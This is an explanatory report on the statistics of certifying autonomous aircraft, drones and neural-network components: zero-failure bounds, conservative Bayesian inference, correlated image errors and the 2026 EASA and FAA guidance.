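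The manufacturer simulates thousands of landings, randomly varying the wind, turbulence, aircraft weight and errors in the radio guidance beam. This gives a distribution of touchdown points, from which engineers calculate the probability of landing outside the limits. They then compare the distribution with a limited number of real landings.

A simplified example shows why a modest number of trials can be enough. If an aircraft's outer wheels are five metres from its middle, it can land up to 16 metres off the centreline. In the simulation, its sideways position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.8 metres, so the probability of exceeding 16 metres is about 10⁻⁸. If 100 real landings show the same spread, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 3.25 metres. At that value, the probability is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, just within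 the limit.

The result depends on the normal curve remaining accurate almost five standard deviations from the centre, where 100 landings provide no data. Even a safe landing is informative because the engineers measure a distance each time. If they recorded only whether the aircraft stayed within 16 metres, 100 successes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, just that the failure probability was below 3 per cent.

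The precedent of automatic landing applies only partly to detect and avoid. Like automatic landings, an autonomous drone's safe encounters produce useful measurements, such as the distance at which it detects a helicopter. But an automatic landing always follows much the same path towards a surveyed runway, and its main disturbances are well understood. A drone may meet many kinds of aircraft from any direction, and some of their pilots will react to it. The landing limit is also 10⁻⁶ per landing, which is much easier to support with evidence than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

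### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

More runs bring the estimate closer to the model's accident probability, which may be far from the real one. In the Boeing example, adding wind raised the calculated probability by a factor of 5 × 10²⁴, and adding light turbulence raised it by a further factor of 1,500. Extra runs of the windless model would not have revealed either effect.

The distribution chosen for the altimeter error matters just as much. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak assumed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 feet, purely as an illustration. Without wind, the aircraft hits the ground only if it flies about 1,400 feet too low and the pilot takes more than three minutes to notice. An error that large has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ under the normal distribution, but about 10⁻⁹ under a double-exponential distribution with the same standard deviation. Estimates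 such as 10⁻¹⁸ therefore show that the algorithm can reach very rare events in a model, but they are not credible as the accident rate of a real aircraft.

Test flights can limit the model error, though not by much on their own. During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate its simulation. If 279 randomly chosen encounters had all matched the simulation, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that it was seriously wrong in fewer than about 1.1 per cent of such encounters. In the worst case every one of those would end in a collision:

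P(collision) ≤ P(collision in the simulation) + 0.011

Even if the simulation gave a probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter, these flights alone would support a figure of only about 1 per cent per encounter. Real test encounters are also not a random sample, because the team has to choose geometries that keep the aircraft safely apart. Katz and colleagues say such flights are not intended to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements.

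To do better, engineers validate the parts of the simulation separately, because they can test each part far more often than they can fly a whole encounter. Suppose that two sensors must both miss an aircraft for a collision to occur, and each missed ten of 10,000 test targets. If the sensors miss independently, the best estimate is that both miss once in a million encounters. Allowing for sampling error, each sensor's true miss rate could be as high as 1.7 in 1,000, which would raise the estimate about threefold, to 2.9 in a million. But if the same haze blinds both sensors, they could miss together as often as 1.7 times in 1,000, and only a joint test in haze would reveal this.

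Once the inputs have ranges instead of single values, the analyst can recalculate the result with the least favourable values in those ranges. This takes little computation with Romani de Oliveira and Musiak's boxes, because changing the assumed altimeter errors changes the weight of each box but does not require new simulated flights.

EASA requires evidence that a simulation is realistic but sets no numerical test for realism. A designer who uses simulation to show that a parachute makes a crash less deadly must justify that the simulated environment is valid. An operator who uses simulation to validate emergency procedures at the medium level must prove that the simulation is representative for that purpose.

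Ordinary flying can also reveal problems that simulations and scripted tests have missed. After its scripted tests, the ACAS Xa team flew the system across the United States for nine months in normal traffic. According to Katz and colleagues, these flights showed that the traffic alert logic needed updating and the tracking algorithms needed further adjustment.

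## What flight hours without an accident can prove

Suppose that an aircraft has accidents at random, at a constant rate of λ per flight hour. The probability that it flies *T* hours without one is

exp(−λT).

This falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. If an aircraft has flown *T* hours without an accident, then either its rate is below 3/T or it has had luck that comes at most one time in twenty. Engineers express this as 95 per cent confidence that

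accident rate < 3 ÷ hours flown.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Accident-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3,000,000,000 | 1,000 years |

A single accident during the count raises the 3 in this formula to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence means an aircraft with a worse accident rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The 95 per cent figure is not the probability that the aircraft is safe enough, which also depends on how plausible a good rate was before the test began.

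### Two arguments from 1993

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that nobody can show by testing that software is as reliable as an airliner needs. Their argument has five premises:

1. Life-critical software may fail with a probability of only about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a flight of one to ten hours.
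2. The inputs that trigger software errors arrive unpredictably in flight, so the failures behave like random events.
3. Measuring a failure rate directly takes at least as long as the average wait for one failure.
4. Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed does not shorten the wait enough.
5. Running several versions of a program side by side helps only if they fail independently, and confirming that takes as long as testing the whole system.

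The third premise restates the zero-failure bound. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, a failure occurs on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, which 10,000 copies tested continuously would take 114 years to accumulate.

For the fourth premise, Butler and Finelli used an experiment in which researchers repaired six programs one bug at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

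The fifth premise concerns a common protection against software errors, in which three teams each write a program to the same specification and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

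Even a long test may not reveal whether versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and that two fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A century of testing would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate near 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁷. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Those versions were much less reliable than flight software, so the experiment does not show how often more reliable versions fail together, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could.

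The other classic argument, by Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), allows the assessor to bring in beliefs from outside the test. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure

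probability of surviving *s* more hours = t ÷ (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. After 100,000 failure-free hours, the chance of failure in the next hour is still about 10⁻⁵.

An assessor with a more favourable prior can reach 10⁻⁹ after a short test, but only if they almost believed it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered what could justify such a belief, including good development practice, the record of earlier products and mathematical proof, and judged that none of these supports a belief that strong. This judgement is the premise most open to dispute, because it depends on how much a careful assessor may infer from good engineering.

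The aviation community has largely accepted this conclusion. According to Annighoefer and colleagues, avionics safety rests on an audited development process because measuring such rates is infeasible.

### Adding other evidence to the flight hours

These arguments don't apply to some systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that if a system handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing could reach the 10⁻⁹ range in 1.3 years, but a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second.

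Conservative Bayesian inference is a more general approach. It needs only part of a prior, such as 90 per cent confidence that the design meets its engineering goal, which many assessors can justify even though few can justify a complete prior. The result is the lowest confidence after the test that any prior consistent with this partial belief would give.

Let *a* be the assessor's initial confidence that the accident rate is no higher than a goal *g*, and let *b* be the looser limit that the aircraft has to meet. In the worst case, a good aircraft has a rate of exactly *g* and a bad one has a rate just above *b*, because these are the hardest to tell apart. After *T* hours without an accident, the confidence that the rate is within *b* is then

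a·exp(−gT) ÷ [a·exp(−gT) + (1 − a)·exp(−bT)].

With *g* at 10⁻¹⁰ and *b* at 10⁻⁹, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes this long:

| Initial confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ | Accident-free hours needed | Time for the same 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion | 1,090 years |
| 90% | 830 million | 277 years |
| 94% | 210 million | 71 years |
| 95% | None | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the method as a way to reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount, provided the assessor starts with fairly high confidence. At a target of 10⁻⁹, nearly all of the final confidence comes from that initial confidence. Ten accident-free years with this fleet, or 30 million hours, would raise an assessor's confidence from 90 to only 90.2 per cent. This result supports Littlewood and Strigini's argument more than it rebuts it. The method is useful mainly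 because it shows how much of the final confidence came from flying and how much the assessor already had.

A vague prior can greatly reduce the number of successes an assessor requires. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many times in a row software must act correctly to justify a 99 per cent chance that it will also do so on the next 46 occasions. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 successes. If the assessor commits to only a few broad features of that prior, the worst case requires between 39,000 and 47,000. The calculation assumes that successive outcomes are independent, and they note that modest correlations can change the answer significantly.

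*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how a failure affects confidence in a monitor that decides whether to overrule a driverless car's plan. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the combined failure probability is below about 10⁻¹⁰, and otherwise assumes only that it is not zero. After one failure of a known type, the conservative confidence drops to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it.

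Confidence is zero because the assessor assumed so little. Those assumptions allow that every good monitor makes only the other type of mistake, in which case this failure proves that the monitor is bad. An assessor who can justify a tiny minimum probability for each type of mistake can recover some confidence. So can one whose records show a failure but not its type, but Salako and Muhammad warn that this recovery may be dangerously optimistic. An operator of autonomous drones therefore needs logs that show whether the monitor missed a helicopter or made the drone swerve needlessly.

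### Where testing is enough

These objections matter much less when the permitted rate is high. SORA's lower grades permit a loss of control once in ten, a hundred or a thousand hours, so the zero-failure bound requires only 30, 300 or 3,000 hours of flying. EASA accepts these totals for SAIL I, II and III if the drone never loses control during the test, but considers the method infeasible from SAIL IV upwards. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also allows the method for SAIL IV, with 30,000 hours of flying, in its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology*. Thirty drones could reach that total by flying 1,000 hours each, which is expensive but possible.

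The test is harder to pass than the permitted rate suggests. A drone that loses control on average once in 1,000 hours, the SAIL III limit, has a 5 per cent chance of flying 3,000 hours without doing so. A manufacturer that wants a 90 per cent chance of passing needs a drone that loses control only about once in 28,500 hours.

EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) requires the flights to cover the conditions in which the drone will operate, and recommends that the manufacturer plan for remote pilots with limited experience. EASA may accept ground or laboratory tests in place of some flights if they give at least as much confidence. Relying on simulated hours alone would introduce the simulation's errors into the evidence.

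Even at SAIL III, the manufacturer needs evidence other than flight hours for some requirements, such as those on how carefully it developed the software. Where EASA considers the SAIL demonstration sufficient for containment, it also assumes that the drone escapes into neighbouring areas at most a tenth as often as it may lose control. Flying 3,000 hours without either event supports a rate of only 10⁻³ per hour for each, so the extra factor of ten does not come from the flight hours.

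In the United States, the FAA approves small drones through what it calls durability and reliability testing, which FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes as the first process of its kind in the world. According to ASTM (2020), a standards body, its companion test standard covers electric drones that fly no higher than 400 feet, stay away from open-air crowds and have at most 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, about as much as a 25 kg aircraft at 190 km/h. One pilot may supervise up to 20 of them.

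The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5 delivery drone leaves the number of flight hours to a separate means of compliance. It bases the testing on the limits of the operating environment that the applicant declares, whereas an earlier version used population density. The flights must produce no failure that leads to a crash, a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. The drone must also fly at 5 per cent above its maximum weight without losing control.

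In 2022, the Matternet M2 became the first drone to earn an FAA type certificate, the agency's approval of a design. According to O'Connor's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*, it carries two kilograms up to 20 kilometres and had flown paid deliveries with UPS since 2019. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023) presents the American method as an alternative to Europe's own for showing that a design is good enough for SAIL III.

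For air taxis and other vertical take-off aircraft in its most demanding category, EASA provides for at least 150 hours of "function and reliability" flying, and 150 more if safety-critical technology is new. Three hundred hours without a catastrophe support a rate below 10⁻² per hour, which is ten million times the limit of 10⁻⁹. Such flights can expose frequent faults, but analysis has to support the claim about rare ones.

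### What voids the count

The bound assumes that one unchanged aircraft flew every hour and that future flights will resemble past ones. Software updates break the first assumption. EASA freezes the design before testing starts, and a later change may invalidate the hours already flown. In extreme cases the manufacturer has to restart testing, which EASA normally expects when the change comes early in testing.

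Frequent software updates limit what service experience can show. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft receives new software every three months, each version flies 750,000 hours. An accident-free record for one version supports a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and even after twenty years the latest version's record would support no lower rate. Combining the hours from different versions requires an argument that the updates did not make the aircraft less safe. Salako and Muhammad describe recent methods that apply evidence from one version to the next, but these require a justified belief that the new version is at least as good as the old one or has no faults.

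Restarting the count after a repair can make the test less strict, even though it seems cautious. Suppose a drone loses control once in 1,000 hours on average and none of the manufacturer's repairs helps. Each new 3,000-hour campaign has a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a loss of control, so after 14 attempts the drone will more likely than not have passed. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation and assume the repair changed nothing.

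New places and weather undermine the second assumption. Imagine that a drone flies 3,000 hours without losing control, of which 30 were in rain. Those 30 hours support a rate in rain of only one in ten. If the operator moves to a city where it rains during a fifth of the flights, the same record allows an overall rate of

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 losses of control per hour,

twenty times the SAIL III limit. EASA does let an operator use its record to move up a grade. One that flies at SAIL II over up to 500 people per square kilometre may, after 3,000 hours without losing control, fly at SAIL III over up to 5,000. Everything else must stay the same, and the operator must show that the denser area brings no new hazards or that it has dealt with them. That may be hard for a drone that navigates by camera, since a denser area also has taller buildings and more cranes.

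Test hours can also differ from service hours in less visible ways. Ten new drones that fly 300 hours each provide the required 3,000 hours, but they cannot reveal a bearing that wears out after 800 hours. EASA therefore bases the permitted life of such parts on the test aircraft that flew the most hours. A backup that never had to act during the campaign has hardly been tested, and the CAA requires deliberately induced failures where ordinary flights are not enough. The CAA also warns that operating time may not allow an accurate analysis of software, and recommends methods such as model checking instead.

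### Learning from long service

Airliners are very safe, and the sociologist John Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and later in his book *Rational Accidents* that the industry knows this from decades of service rather than from the tests and calculations used to certify them. In his view, every test differs from real flight in some respects, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. At one failure in a billion hours, a small error in that judgement can outweigh everything the test measured. The industry learned how reliable airliners are in service, while manufacturers changed their designs slowly and investigators studied each accident. This knowledge applies to new models because they resemble the old ones.

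The accident record supports Downer for airliners as a whole. In 2023, an unusually good year, they had one fatal accident in about 58 million flight hours, which supports a rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But service cannot confirm the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for an individual failure condition. Even a successful type that flew 60 million hours without a particular failure would only support a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the limit. Supporting 10⁻⁹ would take three billion hours without the failure, which the world's airliners would need about 51 years to fly at 2023 traffic levels. So if Downer is right about certification, nobody knows whether each failure condition on an airliner meets the limit. Service shows only that all of them together rarely cause an accident.

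Many new aircraft types were safe from their first year, before they had any service record of their own. Defenders of certification can cite this as evidence that certification works, while Downer argues that the record of the earlier designs they resembled also applied to them. The Boeing 737 MAX is a problem for both arguments. It was the latest version of a design from the 1960s, but one new function was enough to cause two crashes, and the certification analysis had not caught the problem. Resemblance to a proven aircraft is therefore weak evidence about the parts that are new.

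Downer's argument implies that the first passengers on a new autonomous aircraft would fly at an unknown level of risk. The motors and structure may closely resemble ones already in service, but the functions that replace the pilot do not. Developers are also likely to update these functions most often, so they are the least likely to build up a long record in any one version.

The strongest reply is that an autonomous aircraft can build its record where mistakes do little harm. Its software can run on crewed aircraft without controlling them, so engineers can compare its decisions with the pilots'. It can then fly cargo over nearly empty land and move to busier places as the hours accumulate. Salako and Muhammad describe how Bishop and colleagues formalised a similar plan for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". Each period of safe operation justifies a prediction about safety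 in the next, limited period, and that prediction determines how far the operator may expand.

This could work for SORA's ground target. A drone at SAIL III may start with one loss of control per 1,000 hours, because each loss is expected to kill only 0.001 people. If 1,000 such drones each flew 3,000 hours in a year without losing control, their record would support a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would meet the target even where every loss of control killed someone. This assumes that the design stayed the same and that busier places brought no new dangers. Downer could object that engineers would still be judging whether one place is enough like the next, although a misjudgement over farmland would probably kill nobody. The same fleet would need a thousand years to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ for passengers.

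## Setting and checking targets for machine-learned components

Many functions that replace a pilot, such as recognising a runway or another aircraft, depend on neural networks. Developers fit a network to thousands of labelled examples instead of writing rules. Conventional safety analysis does not assign software a failure rate, but networks that interpret camera images make mistakes often enough for engineers to count them and set numerical targets. Checking whether a network meets its targets is harder, because consecutive images resemble each other and test images may differ from those in service.

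### A failure probability for a fixed network

Once developers finish training a network and freeze it, it is a fixed mathematical function. The same image always produces the same output. Chance enters only through the images, because nobody knows exactly which ones the aircraft will meet. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines the failure probability of a network as the share of its future inputs that it gets wrong:

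failure probability = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the network receives input *x*, and e(x) is 1 if its output for *x* is wrong and 0 otherwise.

A network's failure probability depends on the conditions in which it works as well as on the network itself. Suppose that a network misses every sign with a low sun behind it and finds all the others. If 2 per cent of the images in service show a low sun behind the sign, its failure probability is 2 per cent. At an airport where 10 per cent do, the same network has a failure probability of 10 per cent.

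The definition would not hold for a network that kept learning in flight, because e(x) would keep changing. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed and operate within a defined operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

In principle the formula also applies to ordinary software, but developers correct the errors they find in it, and the remaining errors are too rare to measure. With a network, correcting the answer to one image requires retraining, which may change the answers to others, and a few thousand test images may be enough to estimate how often the network fails. A failure probability is therefore easier to defend for a network than for a conventional program, at least while the failure rate is high.

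Pai includes the network's mistakes in the fault tree as an event with its own probability, alongside the hardware failures, but still leaves out errors in the conventional software. Giving the network's mistakes a probability departs from established practice, and Pai defends it as a way of setting requirements.

### Twelve images of a sign

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network is used to detect the sign in images from a forward-facing camera. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the warning is a backup in case they are distracted, so its failure counts as minor and may occur up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour. The safety analysis allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the machine-learned component misses. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this figure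 to get a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. The network examines 12 images in that time, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, consecutive or not.

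The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent,

P(sign missed) = sum from k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The total would reach the limit at a miss rate of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave some margin.

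A system could thus miss only one sign in 20,000 even if its network misses the sign in one image out of ten. By the same formula, the tolerable miss rate would fall to about 0.08 if the voting rule required seven detections and rise to about 0.17 if it required only five. Requiring fewer detections also makes the system more likely to confirm a sign that is not there. Pai leaves such false alarms to later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic if they ignore them.

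The independence assumption has a much larger effect. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light. If the network that misses signs against a low sun is used at an airport where one approach in ten has a low sun, its miss rate is the required 0.1 per image. But on those approaches it misses the sign in all 12 images, so the system misses one sign in ten.

| How the misses occur, with an average of 0.1 per image | Signs missed | Compared with the limit |
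|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | One quarter |
| In all 12 images on 1% of approaches, and independently on the rest | 1 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| In all 12 images or in none | 1 × 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

If misses were otherwise independent, the system would meet its limit only if the network missed the sign for the whole approach no more than about once in 6,700 approaches. A test that reports only the average miss rate cannot show whether the network meets this condition.

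Pai accepts that the images are not independent, and holds that engineers may assume independence to set the requirement but not to verify it. They have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences of images against ten requirements, including the limits of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for whole signs and 0.1 for single images.

Pai's reason for allowing the assumption at all is less convincing. Random misses lie between the best case, in which the network always finds the sign, and the worst, in which it always misses, so Pai concludes that the derived requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". That is true only if the images are independent. The low-sun network, for example, meets the requirement for single images but misses signs at 500 times the limit. The requirement is also not strictly necessary. A network that missed every sign in the first six images, while the sign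 was still small, and found it in the last six would detect every sign despite failing on half the images.

The figure of 0.1 is best treated as a starting budget for the people who train the network. The aircraft's safety depends on the limit for whole signs. Checking that limit directly at 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, by the zero-failure bound. Such a test is expensive but conceivable for a minor failure on a taxiing aircraft.

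### How many samples a test needs

A network usually does better on the data it learned from than on new data, and machine-learning researchers call the difference the generalisation gap. Pai uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to work out how many samples would keep a measured error rate close to the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is how far the measured rate may be from the true one, and δ limits the probability that it is further off than that. In the example, a measured miss rate of 0.1 must not conceal a true rate above 0.124. Pai takes half of this difference as the tolerance, 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001:

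n ≥ ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 independent samples.

The 12 images from one approach are so similar that it is more cautious to count them as one sample and collect 26,393 approaches. If each image counted as a sample, 2,200 approaches would be enough.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the errors, so it is pessimistic. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative that needs fewer samples. At a miss rate of 0.1, it would require about 6,800 independent samples for the same tolerance and confidence.

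The worst-case formula becomes useless for very rare errors because the number of samples grows with the square of the precision. Suppose that a network makes no mistakes at all in its test, and its developers want 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below a given value:

| Error rate to be shown | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Samples by the zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 18,000 | 300 |
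| 10⁻³ | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 18 billion | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

At a target of 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 600 million times as many test samples as the zero-failure bound. It allows for as much random variation as there would be if the network were wrong half the time. The zero-failure bound makes no such allowance, so it is the better choice when the network makes no errors in the test.

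A camera that takes ten images a second would collect three billion in nine and a half years and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in nearly six billion years. The images in either set would not be independent samples. If each airline landing supplied one independent sample of a runway, collecting three billion would take about 85 years at 2023 traffic levels.

The strongest reason to accept Pai's rule is that an engineer who assumed the 12 images were independent could claim a 10⁻⁹ probability of missing a sign after testing only 150 images. A test of 150 independent images without a miss would support a miss rate below 2 per cent per image. Under the voting rule, a network with a 2 per cent miss rate would miss fewer than one sign in a billion if the 12 images were independent. The engineer's claim would be false if the network missed the sign in every image on one approach in a million.

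### Whether the test data resemble the flights

Both sample-size formulas apply only if each kind of image is as common in the test set as in service. A larger test set does not help if it leaves out something the aircraft will meet. Real images of landings are scarce, so developers rely heavily on synthetic ones.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) measured how well networks find runways in such images. The researchers generated about 110,000 pictures of approaches to 260 busy airports, using three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The operational design domain covers aircraft from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold and up to three degrees to either side of the centreline, with limits on height and attitude. The researchers also labelled runways for which the aircraft was just outside the domain, with at least one quantity past its limit but within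 twice that limit.

One network learned to find only the runways inside the domain, and another learned to find runways inside and outside it. Both were tested at airports absent from the training data of both. The second column gives average precision, which rewards finding runways and penalises false detections. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true outlines is at least half of the total area they cover together. A perfect score is 1.

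| Trained to find | Score inside the domain | Runways found just outside it, of 8,178 |
|---|---|---|
| Runways inside the domain | 0.967 | 4,632 (57%) |
| Runways inside and just outside | 0.870 | 7,808 (95%) |

The second network's score is lower mostly because runways it finds outside the domain count as false detections. When the researchers counted those runways as valid targets, it also scored 0.967. The first network performed as intended, since its developers did not train it to find runways outside the domain. But its results show how quickly performance can fall a few degrees beyond a boundary that the aircraft may cross in a gust.

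A rough calculation shows why this matters for a safety target. Suppose that one landing in 1,000 strays just outside the domain and that the system relies on a single image. If the first network misses 43 per cent of runways there, it adds

0.001 × 0.43 = 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ missed runways per landing,

even if it is perfect inside the domain. The second network would add about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Training it beyond the boundary reduces this contribution almost tenfold, but there will be another boundary further out.

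The source of the images also affected performance. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven further networks on different combinations of the five sources. The one trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from everywhere else. The network trained on all five sources had the best average. A developer with only X-Plane images would have seen a good test result, with no warning that it depended on how X-Plane draws runways. Even the best network could do poorly on real runways, because all five sources are synthetic.

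The score of 0.967 cannot go into a fault tree, for several reasons. It combines missed runways with false detections and is not the probability of either. The researchers spread the aircraft's positions evenly over the permitted range, whereas most real approaches stay near the middle. They used only good weather, partly because some of the image sources can't produce anything else, and discarded images in which runway markings were missing or badly degraded. Discarding these images was reasonable because the flaws came from the imagery, but markings on real runways also wear away.

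The test set also provides less evidence than its size suggests. It contains 53,610 appearances of runways inside the domain, but they come from about 130 airports, half of the total. If a network's mistakes depend mainly on the airport, for example on the colour of the ground beside the runway, the effective sample size is closer to 130. A perfect result at 130 randomly chosen airports would show only that, with 95 per cent confidence, the network fails at fewer than 2.3 per cent of similar airports.

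Even representative data go out of date. If a few smoky summers make haze more common, a network that often misses runways in haze will fail more often overall. Pai notes that the failure probability is constant only while the mix of inputs stays the same, so a safety objective for a network also needs to state how long the mix can reasonably be assumed to stay the same.

This kind of drift is hard to detect from the network's output alone. If the network misses a sign, the error doesn't appear in the log unless another source, such as an airport map, shows that a sign was there. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks manufacturers to decide in advance which data to record, and to set thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their assumptions about the operational design domain still hold.

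EASA also expects the system to detect inputs outside the domain and to stay safe when they occur. This is fairly simple for a sensor that outputs a few numbers, because the system can compare each one with its limits. It is much harder for images, because nobody can define the limits of a runway's appearance in terms of pixels. EASA suggests using a second algorithm that checks whether an image resembles the training data, but that algorithm will also make mistakes.

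One alternative to more data is to study how the network reaches its answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that assuring a network in practice often amounts to measuring its performance on test data, although the airborne software standard DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification. The paper proposes analysing the internal workings of a network that locates runways. This might reveal, for instance, that the network relies on something other than the runway. The paper also notes that it is not yet possible to fully explain every decision a deep network makes.

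### What regulators accept in 2026

EASA's guidance takes much the same approach as Pai. Where a manufacturer needs a numerical safety assessment, it should use its performance measurements to estimate conservatively how often each type of failure will occur. It then adds a margin for the generalisation gap and works out how later processing, such as the vote over 12 images, changes the probability of failure. EASA admits that connecting machine-learning probabilities with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

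The guidance addresses some of the problems described above. It states that generalisation bounds hold only on average over all inputs, and that manufacturers should look for regions of the domain where errors are unusually common. Conditions with a low sun would be one such region. If a design relies on two independent networks, the manufacturer should check that their errors are uncorrelated.

The guidance also limits what a network may do. Because of the lack of experience, EASA said in 2024 that it would initially accept no machine-learned parts at development assurance levels A or B, which leaves level C, normally used for major failures, as the highest available. This would allow Pai's warning system, whose failure is minor, but not a network that was the only means of finding the runway on a pilotless passenger aircraft. The restriction is sensible because nobody can test a network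 to 10⁻⁹, but it excludes many of the functions that an autonomous aircraft needs most.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

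In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its guidance, with consultation open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Autonomous aircraft fit the latter category. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) said that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether their data are representative and how they will detect drift after deployment, but it gave no numerical test for either.

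Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. It will be numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on example applications and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

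The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work but does not specify what evidence from a manufacturer would be enough. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service, and favours gradual introduction, starting where the risk is low.

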